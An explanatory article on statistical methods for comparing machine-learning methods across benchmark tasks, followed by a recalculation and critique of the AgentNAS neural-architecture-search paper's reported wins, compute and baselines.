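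Probability of improvement compares two methods directly. For each task, it pairs every run of the new method with every run of the old one and calculates the share of pairs the new method wins, counting ties as half. It then averages these shares over tasks. Suppose the new method's three runs score 70, 74 and 78 on one task, and the old method's score 71, 72 and 73. The run with 70 beats none of the old runs, and the other two beat all three, so the probability is 6/9, or 67%. Agarwal and colleagues found that many claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. At 60%, the old method would still win four out of ten comparisons between single runs. Like ranks, this measure ignores the size of the wins, so a reliable gain of 0.1 points can get the same score as a reliable gain of 10.

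They also recommend performance profiles, which are curves showing the share of runs that score above each threshold. Agent C scores above 0.6 in 10% of its runs, and agent D does so in all of its runs. Above 0.9, C's share is still 10% and D's is zero. The curves cross, so which agent is better depends on the score a user needs. A profile shows much more than a mean, but it isn't a single number. It also relies on the same normalised scores, so a badly chosen starting solution would distort it too.

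The choice of summary sometimes hardly matters. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics. Leaving out any one metric, weighting some more heavily or using the median instead of the mean never changed the top three models. The ranking by median had a Kendall's τ of 0.974 with the original, where 1 means identical order. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so swapping one pair would give this value. *FinTrace* combined metrics rather than tasks, but researchers could run the same checks on a table of tasks in minutes.

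### Comparing two methods at a time

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods separately, so that no third method can affect the result. The simplest such test is the sign test, which counts how many tasks each method wins. If two methods are equally good, each should win about half, and the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the actual one would be. The split has to be quite lopsided to be significant at the 5% level. Five wins out of five is not enough, because one of two equal methods would win all five about 6% of the time. With ten tasks, a method has to win at least nine.

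The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes some account of how large the differences are. It ranks the differences between two methods on each task from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. If the smaller total is low enough, the difference is significant. When Demšar compared the default version of C4.5 with the version that tuned m on 14 datasets, the totals were 93 and 12, and a smaller total of 21 or less is significant for that many datasets. The Nemenyi test had found no significant difference between these versions at the 5% level, because it used only their ranks among four methods and corrected for all six pairs. With a strict correction for six pairs, the Wilcoxon result would be borderline.

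The sign test and the Wilcoxon test can give different results. Agent D beat agent C on nine of ten tasks, which is significant under the sign test. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size. The ranks of D's nine small wins add up to 45, and its one large loss has rank 10. With ten tasks, the smaller total has to be 8 or less, so the difference isn't significant under this test. D wins more often, but it is uncertain whether its typical advantage outweighs the occasional large loss.

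Unlike the sign test, the Wilcoxon test requires differences that can be ranked by size across tasks. If one task uses accuracy and another uses millimetres of rain, someone has to decide whether 2 points is a larger difference than 0.4 millimetres. Normalising the scores can solve this, but it brings back the problem with small gaps.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Ten equally good methods form 45 pairs, and about two would appear significantly different at the 5% level by chance. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want researchers to use a stricter threshold when they test more pairs. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reply that the result for a pair then depends again on which other methods are in the comparison. They took four time-series classifiers and combined them with every possible set of four others from a pool of 19, which gave 3,876 tables. With the widely used Holm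 correction, the tables showed four different patterns of significant differences among the same four classifiers, and the most common pattern appeared in fewer than half the tables.

They would drop the correction and treat the p-value as a description of how different two sets of results are, not as a prediction about new tasks. This keeps the results stable, but readers have to remember that a few of the 45 pairs will look significant by chance. The disagreement matters less for a paper about one new agent, because there is only one comparison per baseline. If the paper prints the uncorrected p-values, readers can apply whatever correction they prefer.

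The Multiple Comparison Matrix, a proposed format for reporting results, has a cell for each pair of methods. In the cell for the classifiers MultiROCKET and ROCKET, MultiROCKET has a mean accuracy 1.19 points higher, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0023. A reader can see that the advantage is fairly consistent but small. Adding another classifier would not change any of these numbers.

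The matrix grows quickly, from ten pairs for five methods to 190 for 20, so a shorter version compares only the new methods with the existing ones. A more serious weakness is that the matrix orders methods by their mean score. This is reasonable for 108 datasets that all use accuracy, but a table that mixes accuracies with forecast errors would have the same problem that led Demšar to recommend ranks.

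A high p-value in one of these cells doesn't mean that two methods are equally good. The p-value for ROCKET and InceptionTime is 0.15, which many readers would take as a draw. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also report a Bayesian test, which gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better by a meaningful amount and a 17.3% probability that there is no meaningful difference. That leaves a 5% probability that InceptionTime is better by a meaningful amount. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a p-value, but someone has to decide how large a difference is meaningful.

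Pairwise comparisons may also produce no overall winner. If three methods finish in the order X, Y, Z on one task, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on a third, then X beats Y on two tasks, Y beats Z on two and Z beats X on two. All three would tie on average rank.

### Ratings like those in chess

Elo-type ratings turn pairwise wins into a single scale. Most rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a strength s and assumes that

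probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and converts them to ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

These ratings are most useful when some results are missing. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applies them to recommendation algorithms because running every algorithm on every dataset can take too much computation. Average ranks are hard to interpret when results are missing, since a method that skipped the tasks with the strongest competitors would get a better rank than it deserved. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of the competitors each method was compared with.

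When every method has run on every task, however, ratings put the methods in the same order as average ranks. In the five-task example, A wins six of its ten comparisons with B and the copy, while B wins seven of its ten, so B would also get the higher rating. Like an average rank, a rating therefore depends on the other methods in the comparison and ignores the size of the wins. A rating also uses one number for a method's strength on every task, which poorly describes an agent that is excellent with text but weak with images.

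Ratings on public leaderboards also depend on who takes part. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026) rates language models by the votes of visitors to its website. It describes the positions as indicative rather than definitive because the prompts and users are not a representative sample. Researchers who rate agents on a benchmark choose the tasks, and a different selection could change the ratings.

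### Gold medals and percentiles in MLE-World

Ko and colleagues show how much the choice of summary can matter when comparing research agents. They examined the final submissions from 306 eight-hour runs, three for each of six policies in each of 17 contests. Under the Pairwise policy, a language model compares candidate programs two at a time until one is left. Under Fusion, it combines ideas from the candidates into a new program. Base AIDE, a third policy, is the ordinary agent without predictions.

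| Policy | Gold medals in 51 runs | Gold rate | Any medal | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 8 | 15.7% | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| Base AIDE | 6 | 11.8% | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Fusion | 3 | 5.9% | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |

Pairwise led Fusion by 9.8 percentage points in gold medal rate but trailed it by 4.4 points in mean percentile. Even the ordinary agent won twice as many golds as Fusion, although its mean percentile was more than ten points lower.

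Twelve of the 17 contests produced no golds, while one, on detecting insults in online comments, supplied 17 of the 31 golds across all six policies. Only 50 teams had entered that contest, so a gold required finishing fifth or better, and 17 of the 18 submissions did. It raised every policy's gold rate by 4 to 6 points but provided almost no evidence about which policy was better. Without the insults contest, Pairwise had five golds and Fusion one.

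Percentiles include information that medal counts leave out. Fusion's valid submissions that didn't win gold beat 45.8% of human entries on average, while Pairwise's beat 35.8%. Pairwise also submitted four invalid files, which counted as zero. In a contest to identify cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had a perfect score, so a submission with an AUC of 0.99996 won no medal but still beat 87.7% of the field.

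Ko and colleagues chose mean percentile as their main measure for these reasons, but they point out that it exaggerates small gains where human scores are close together. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 96.4% was at the 6th percentile and 99.0% was at the 47th. Averaging over 17 contests reduces the effect of any one contest but doesn't remove it.

The figures are also too noisy to show which of the two policies is better. One run changes a policy's gold rate by 2 points, and if the runs are independent, the difference of 9.8 points has a standard error of about 6. Fusion's lead in average percentile is no more certain. In the later twelve-hour runs, Fusion averaged 47.5 and Pairwise 47.1. Someone who can discard failures may prefer a policy with more golds, and someone who needs a dependable result may prefer one with a higher average, but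 these runs don't establish which policy is better for either of them.

### Publishing the individual scores

Readers can calculate any of these summaries if they have each method's score on each task, preferably for every run. Public scores also make mistakes easier to find. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) describes how a reader of a large comparison of methods for predicting software faults noticed that one method had a higher mean than another but a worse rank score. This can happen without any error, so the reader checked the raw results and found that the method with the higher mean had been better on all three products in one of the datasets. The means were correct, but the researchers' code for the Nemenyi test contained a mistake.

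## One published comparison recalculated

The AgentNAS figures given earlier come from a paper that Jeong and colleagues published in July 2026. AgentNAS won on 11 of 17 tasks. On the ten tasks from NAS-Bench-360, its average rank was 1.50, against 3.60 for a column headed "Expert". The researchers acknowledge that these are single runs and that the baseline numbers come from other papers with different protocols. They also ran most of the control experiments a sceptical reader would ask for, so anyone can recalculate much of the comparison.

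### How AgentNAS works

In the first phase, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training recipe. The program trains each network for 30% of the planned passes over the data, with a limit of one GPU-hour, and shows the language model the validation scores. This continues for up to 160 evaluations. The program then trains the best eight networks in full and keeps the one with the best validation score.

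In the second phase, the language model divides that network into a fixed frame and up to 20 slots, and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each slot. One extra slot changes the learning rate. The third phase uses up to 160 more evaluations for an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes one or two modules in a good combination. On Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere, the first phase reached an error of 45.08%. The evolutionary search replaced two stages of that network and added some layers near the start, which reduced the error to 38.71%.

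The table gives the results on NAS-Bench-360 (lower is better). The wide ResNet is a standard image network. GAEA DARTS is a NAS method that trains one large network containing all its candidate designs and then extracts one.

| Task | Wide ResNet | GAEA DARTS | Expert | einspace | AgentNAS, phase 1 | AgentNAS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 23.35 | 24.02 | 19.39 | 21.47 | 16.74 | 15.50 |
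| Spherical | 85.77 | 48.23 | 67.41 | 66.37 | 45.08 | 38.71 |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 6.78 | 17.67 | 8.73 | 6.37 | 8.35 | 8.04 |
| FSD50K (sounds) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Darcy Flow (fluids) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| PSICOV (proteins) | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 | 4.38 | 3.37 | 3.27 |
| Cosmic (telescope images) | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.127 | 0.730 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
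| ECG (heart signals) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Satellite (land cover) | 15.49 | 12.51 | 19.80 | 12.55 | 11.11 | 10.85 |
| DeepSEA (DNA) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The full system beat all four baselines on eight of these tasks and on three of seven tasks from a second benchmark, Unseen NAS. The first phase alone would have won ten of the 17. The evolutionary search added only one win, on ECG, with 0.27 against 0.28.

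### The models in the Expert column

The expert results come from Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-Bench-360*. They picked one existing hand-designed network for each task by "best-effort search". They report the average of three seeds and list the settings as "default". The only network they describe tuning is the wide ResNet.

| Task | Expert model | Parameters (millions) | AgentNAS parameters (millions) |
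|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-BC | 3.1 | 26.0 |
| Spherical | Spherical convolutional network | 0.16 | 15.4 |
| NinaPro | Small attention network | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| FSD50K | Small VGG-like network | 0.35 | 10.3 |
| Darcy Flow | Fourier Neural Operator | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PSICOV | DEEPCON | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Cosmic | deepCR-mask | 0.10 | 11.2 |
| ECG | One-dimensional ResNet | 16.5 | 0.24 |
| Satellite | ROCKET | 0.48 | 54.7 |
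| DeepSEA | Original DeepSEA network | 60.9 | 25.0 |

Some of these networks suit their task well. The Fourier Neural Operator was designed for problems like Darcy Flow, and deepCR for finding cosmic rays in telescope images. Others suit theirs less well. The spherical network had the best known results on projected handwritten digits, a much easier problem than classifying 100 kinds of photograph. The DeepSEA network came with a dataset of 919 categories, but NAS-Bench-360 uses only 36 of them and 5% of the training data. ROCKET, a linear classifier on top of random filters, did worse on Satellite than every other method in the AgentNAS table, including the untuned wide ResNet.

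"Expert" means a specialist's published network, run by someone else, sometimes on data it wasn't designed for. The agent had also learned about some of this work. On Darcy Flow, all three Claude models that Jeong and colleagues tried proposed a Fourier Neural Operator, the same kind of network as the expert baseline, so the agent won on that task by refining the expert's design.

### What happened to the copied numbers

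The wide ResNet shows how much a copied result can depend on who ran the experiment. Its error on Spherical is 85.77% in NAS-Bench-360, but Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) got 76.32% when they trained the same network in *einspace*, and Jeong and colleagues got 71.65%. Tu and colleagues also tuned it themselves and got 75.46%. The AgentNAS table uses 85.77%, the highest of the four errors. AgentNAS would win on Spherical against any of them, but the 14-point range for this one network is larger than most of the leads in the table.

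The comparison omits a few stronger results. On FSD50K, where lower scores are better, random search in another NAS method's space scored 0.60 in NAS-Bench-360, ahead of the expert's 0.62. On Language, an Unseen NAS task about identifying which language words come from, Jeong and colleagues give 2.08% as the best einspace error, but an appendix by Ericsson and colleagues reports 1.61% for a search that started from a different network, DenseNet121. AgentNAS's single runs still did better, with 0.53 on FSD50K and 0.49% on Language.

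The Cosmic results need to be checked against the code because NAS-Bench-360 describes their metric in two ways. One table gives it as 1 minus AUROC, where random guessing scores about 0.5, but the appendix describes it as a false-negative rate. Jeong and colleagues use 1 minus AUROC. If the copied 0.127 is a false-negative rate, it can't be compared with the agent's 0.051. The einspace result of 0.730 would be worse than random guessing if it is 1 minus AUROC, which suggests that something went wrong there too.

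### Compute and evaluations

On CIFAR-100, AgentNAS used 285 GPU-hours and GAEA DARTS used 9.5. Over all ten tasks, the totals are about 3,400 and 317, a factor of about eleven. AgentNAS ran on RTX 2080 Ti processors and GAEA DARTS on a faster V100, but the difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

AgentNAS had a lower limit than einspace, at 320 evaluations, but each einspace evaluation on Unseen NAS trained a network for eight passes over the data. AgentNAS's final recipes for those tasks used 150 to 300 passes, so a trial at 30% of that length would last 45 to 90 passes unless it reached the time limit. One AgentNAS evaluation could involve six to eleven times as much training as one einspace evaluation. The count of 320 also excludes the full-length training of the eight best networks after each search, first to choose the winner and then again to measure test error,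 which adds up to 32 long runs.

Jeong and colleagues say AgentNAS and einspace used similar computing resources on Unseen NAS. Their elapsed times over the seven tasks were similar, at 450 hours for AgentNAS and 369 for einspace. But AgentNAS had eight GPUs and used about 1,210 GPU-hours. If each einspace search ran on a single GPU, as its description suggests, AgentNAS used more than three times as many GPU-hours, though on older hardware.

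AgentNAS is cheap to run. Jeong and colleagues put the cost of the 17 main runs at $988, or about $58 per task, of which $13 went on the language model. Someone who just wants a good network may not care that GAEA DARTS needs less compute.

### The recipe and the network

AgentNAS chose a training recipe for each task, while einspace used a fixed one for each benchmark, with small adjustments. To separate the recipe's effect from the network's, Jeong and colleagues retrained six of their final networks with einspace's recipe.

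| Task | einspace | AgentNAS network with einspace's recipe | AgentNAS network with its own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.37 | 58.83 | 38.71 |
| NinaPro | 6.37 | 8.50 | 8.04 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Language | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.49 |
| CIFARTile | 37.24 | 17.99 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract | 38.14 | 30.79 | 31.39 |

AgentNAS still wins four of the six, or three if the einspace result on Language is the missing 1.61%. It keeps most of its lead on CIFARTile, where the task is to count the kinds of object in four small pictures, and all of its lead on Chesseract, where the task is to identify who won a chess game. On Spherical, its lead over einspace shrinks from 27.7 points to 7.5, and its network falls well behind GAEA DARTS at 48.23%. On Darcy Flow, AgentNAS had trained for 1,000 passes and einspace for 200. With the shorter recipe, the agent's error is about twice the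 expert's.

This test puts AgentNAS at a disadvantage because its networks were chosen under one recipe and retrained under another, while einspace kept the same recipe it used in its search. The reverse test, training einspace's networks with recipes chosen by the agent, would help show how much of the remaining lead comes from the network.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that changing the network helped. Jeong and colleagues took the first network the agent proposed and let the agent change only its recipe for 160 evaluations. On Spherical, this lowered the error from 77.32% to 68.41%. When the agent could change both the network and the recipe, the error fell to 45.08% after the same number of evaluations. Changing both gave better results on five of the six tasks.

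The exception was Language, where the first network had a test error of 0.32%, lower than the 0.49% from the whole search. The validation scores on this task are also odd. Over ten seeds, the final networks' median error was 6.9% on validation data but 1.8% on test data. One possible reason is that the validation and test sets share words. In *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024) say they kept training words out of both sets, but don't say they kept those two sets apart. AgentNAS adds the validation data to the training data before the final test, so it might have trained on some of the test words. Ericsson and colleagues did the same, so the comparison with einspace would still be fair, but a comparison with a method that used only the training set might not be.

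Network size explains less of the agent's advantage over GAEA DARTS. Jeong and colleagues repeated the search on three tasks, limiting the agent's networks to the size of GAEA DARTS's. The agent's error was still lower: 18.10% against 24.02% on CIFAR-100, 0.014 against 0.229 on Cosmic, and 9.35% against 12.51% on Satellite. On Cosmic and Satellite, the smaller networks also beat the agent's own larger ones. The limit may have led to better designs, or results may simply vary a lot between runs.

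### Ten seeds instead of one

For six tasks, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process, including the search, with ten seeds.

| Task | Seed 42 | Mean and standard deviation of ten seeds | Best baseline in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 38.71 | 45.21 ± 3.93 | 48.23 |
| NinaPro | 8.04 | 8.21 ± 1.46 | 6.37 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.006 | 0.0066 ± 0.0020 | 0.008 |
| Language | 0.49 | 2.10 ± 1.50 | 2.08 |
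| CIFARTile | 8.48 | 9.09 ± 3.35 | 7.72 |
| Chesseract | 31.39 | 34.59 ± 2.82 | 31.17 |

On Spherical, the lead over GAEA DARTS falls from 9.5 points to 3.0. The 95% interval for the agent's average, calculated as for any ten runs, is

45.21 ± 2.26 × 3.93/√10, or 42.4 to 48.0

That just excludes 48.23, but the baseline is uncertain too. Tu and colleagues report it as 48.23 ± 2.87 over three seeds. If 2.87 is a standard deviation, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

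√(3.93²/10 + 2.87²/3) ≈ 2.1

The 95% interval for the agent's lead then runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points, so the two methods may be equally good on this task.

Equal compute might even put GAEA DARTS ahead. AgentNAS used 353 GPU-hours on Spherical, enough for about 21 runs of GAEA DARTS at 16.5 hours each, or perhaps half as many after allowing for the faster processor. If GAEA DARTS's errors follow a bell curve with the reported spread, the best of ten runs would have an error of about 43.8%, lower than AgentNAS's average. This is a rough estimate, since three seeds are too few to measure the spread well and choosing by validation score wouldn't always find the best run. But until someone runs the experiment, which would be easy, the 3-point lead is poor evidence that AgentNAS searches better.

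On Language, the agent's average of 2.10% is just behind the 2.08% in the table and further behind the 1.61% missing from it. The agent's interval runs from 1.0% to 3.2%, which includes both figures, so this is a draw. Using averages where they exist, AgentNAS beats the listed baselines on 10 tasks instead of 11.

Seed 42 did better than the median seed on five of the six tasks. An ordinary seed would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this doesn't suggest that anyone picked it for its results. But the other 11 tasks have only the seed-42 run, and some of those results may be lucky too. The wins on ECG, DeepSEA and Gutenberg (a task about recognising authors) are the least secure, because the agent's error there was only 4% to 7% below the best baseline, while the standard deviation between seeds was at least 8% of the mean on every task with repeated runs. The wins on CIFAR-100,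 Cosmic and Satellite look safer, because the size-limited searches, which amount to a second run, also beat every baseline in the table on those tasks.

The ten seeds also cast doubt on the paper's surprising finding that AgentNAS did worse on Chesseract when told that the data were about chess. AgentNAS isn't normally told what the data in Unseen NAS represent. With this information, its error on Chesseract rose from 31.39% to 35.34%, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that the agent explored the data less because it thought it knew the answer. But the average error without the information was 34.59% across the ten seeds, so the information may have made no difference. The gains on AddNIST and MultNIST, which require arithmetic with handwritten digits, are more convincing in relative terms. The error fell from 2.42% to 0.88% on AddNIST and from 3.53% to 1.03% on MultNIST, below every baseline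 in the paper.

### Average ranks on NAS-Bench-360

The same ten expert results had the best average rank in the table by Ericsson and colleagues, 1.70 among four methods, but their average rank in the AgentNAS table is 3.60. Adding the agent's columns one at a time shows why. The small change from 1.70 to 1.80 occurs because Jeong and colleagues use a different set of wide ResNet results.

| Methods in the table | AgentNAS, full | Expert | GAEA DARTS | einspace | Wide ResNet |
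|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines only | | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 3.20 |
| With the full AgentNAS | 1.30 | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.45 | 4.10 |
| With both AgentNAS columns | 1.50 | 3.60 | 4.25 | 4.35 | 5.00 |

The full system beats the expert model on all ten tasks, which adds 1 to the expert's average rank. The first-phase network beats it on eight, which adds another 0.8. Including this weaker version of the system widens the gap between AgentNAS and the experts from 1.50 to 2.10.

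For six methods and ten tasks, the critical difference is 2.38, so the Nemenyi test shows no significant difference between AgentNAS and the experts. Without the first-phase column, their average ranks differ by 1.50 and the critical difference is 1.93, so the difference is still not significant. With or without that column, AgentNAS is significantly better than GAEA DARTS, einspace and the wide ResNet.

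A direct comparison leads to a different conclusion about the experts. With ten wins out of ten, the sign test gives p = 0.002, which is significant even after a strict correction for four baselines.

Four of the ten wins are narrow, though. On NinaPro, the lead of 0.69 points amounts to four or five of the 659 test examples. On PSICOV, the lead is 0.08, which is smaller than the reported spread of 0.14 in the expert's results. The leads on ECG and DeepSEA are 0.01 and 0.02. If one of the ten wins were a loss, p would be 0.02, and if two were, it would be 0.11.

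Replacing single runs with ten-seed averages barely changes the rankings. AgentNAS still beats the experts in all ten comparisons, and its average rank worsens only from 1.50 to 1.60, because the first-phase network now finishes ahead of the full system on NinaPro. AgentNAS loses most of its lead on Spherical but still ranks first there.

### Average ranks on Unseen NAS

The Unseen NAS results have no column for an expert-built baseline. The strongest baseline combines the best result on each task from six conventional NAS methods. Geada and colleagues ran five of the six, using preset configurations for the established NAS methods. AgentNAS beats the combined baseline on three of the seven tasks but has the better average rank in the paper, though two changes are enough to reverse that order.

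| Calculation | AgentNAS, full | Best of six NAS methods |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.71 | 2.14 |
| With ten-seed averages on three tasks | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| Without the first-phase column | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| With both changes | 1.86 | 1.71 |

AgentNAS still has the lower average error. Its average was 13.06% in the single runs and is 13.84% with the ten-seed averages, against 15.04% for the combined column. Its large wins on Gutenberg and Language outweigh four smaller losses.

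However, the combined column is too strict a standard for claiming that one method is better than another. Its 31.17% on Chesseract comes from random search in a space called Bonsai, and the same method had an error of 75.24% on CIFARTile, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. The seed-42 runs of AgentNAS beat each of the six methods individually on at least five of the seven tasks. These separate comparisons better reflect the choice a user would face, although they still ignore the difference in compute.

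### Which claims survive

The claim about results holds in a narrower form. AgentNAS produced networks that beat the listed baselines on 11 tasks, as the paper says, and one run per task is enough to show this. On Spherical, with 10,000 test images, the winning network's score has a standard error of only about 0.5 points. However, the Cosmic result depends on the metric, and the smallest leads could be due to chance. Beating these baselines also doesn't make a network the best in existence. AgentNAS is not allowed to use pretrained weights, and networks pretrained on much larger image collections have had errors below 10% on CIFAR-100 for years, compared with the agent's 15.50%.

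The evidence supports only parts of the method claim. The recipe experiment supports the claim that letting the agent redesign the network works better than letting it tune only the recipe. Both versions had 160 evaluations, but each was run only once. AgentNAS may also search better than einspace, but it trained its candidates for longer and its lead depends partly on the recipe. There is no comparison with GAEA DARTS at equal compute.

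The evidence for the evolutionary search is mixed. Over ten seeds, the full system was significantly better than the first phase on three of six tasks and had a worse average on the other three. With a strict correction for six tests, only the improvement on Chesseract (p = 0.005) remains significant. The full system also had twice as many evaluations as the first phase. When Jeong and colleagues replaced evolution with random search over the same modules, each method did better on three tasks, much as Li and Talwalkar would have predicted from earlier NAS research.

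The parity claim has no support, because no one with a known budget worked on these tasks by hand. The agent beat the Expert column on all ten tasks, which shows that it improved on ten published networks, most of them small and apparently not tuned for this benchmark. On Satellite, a specialist with the agent's 148 GPU-hours would be unlikely to stop at ROCKET's 19.80% error, since the default wide ResNet reaches 15.49% after four and a half hours of training.
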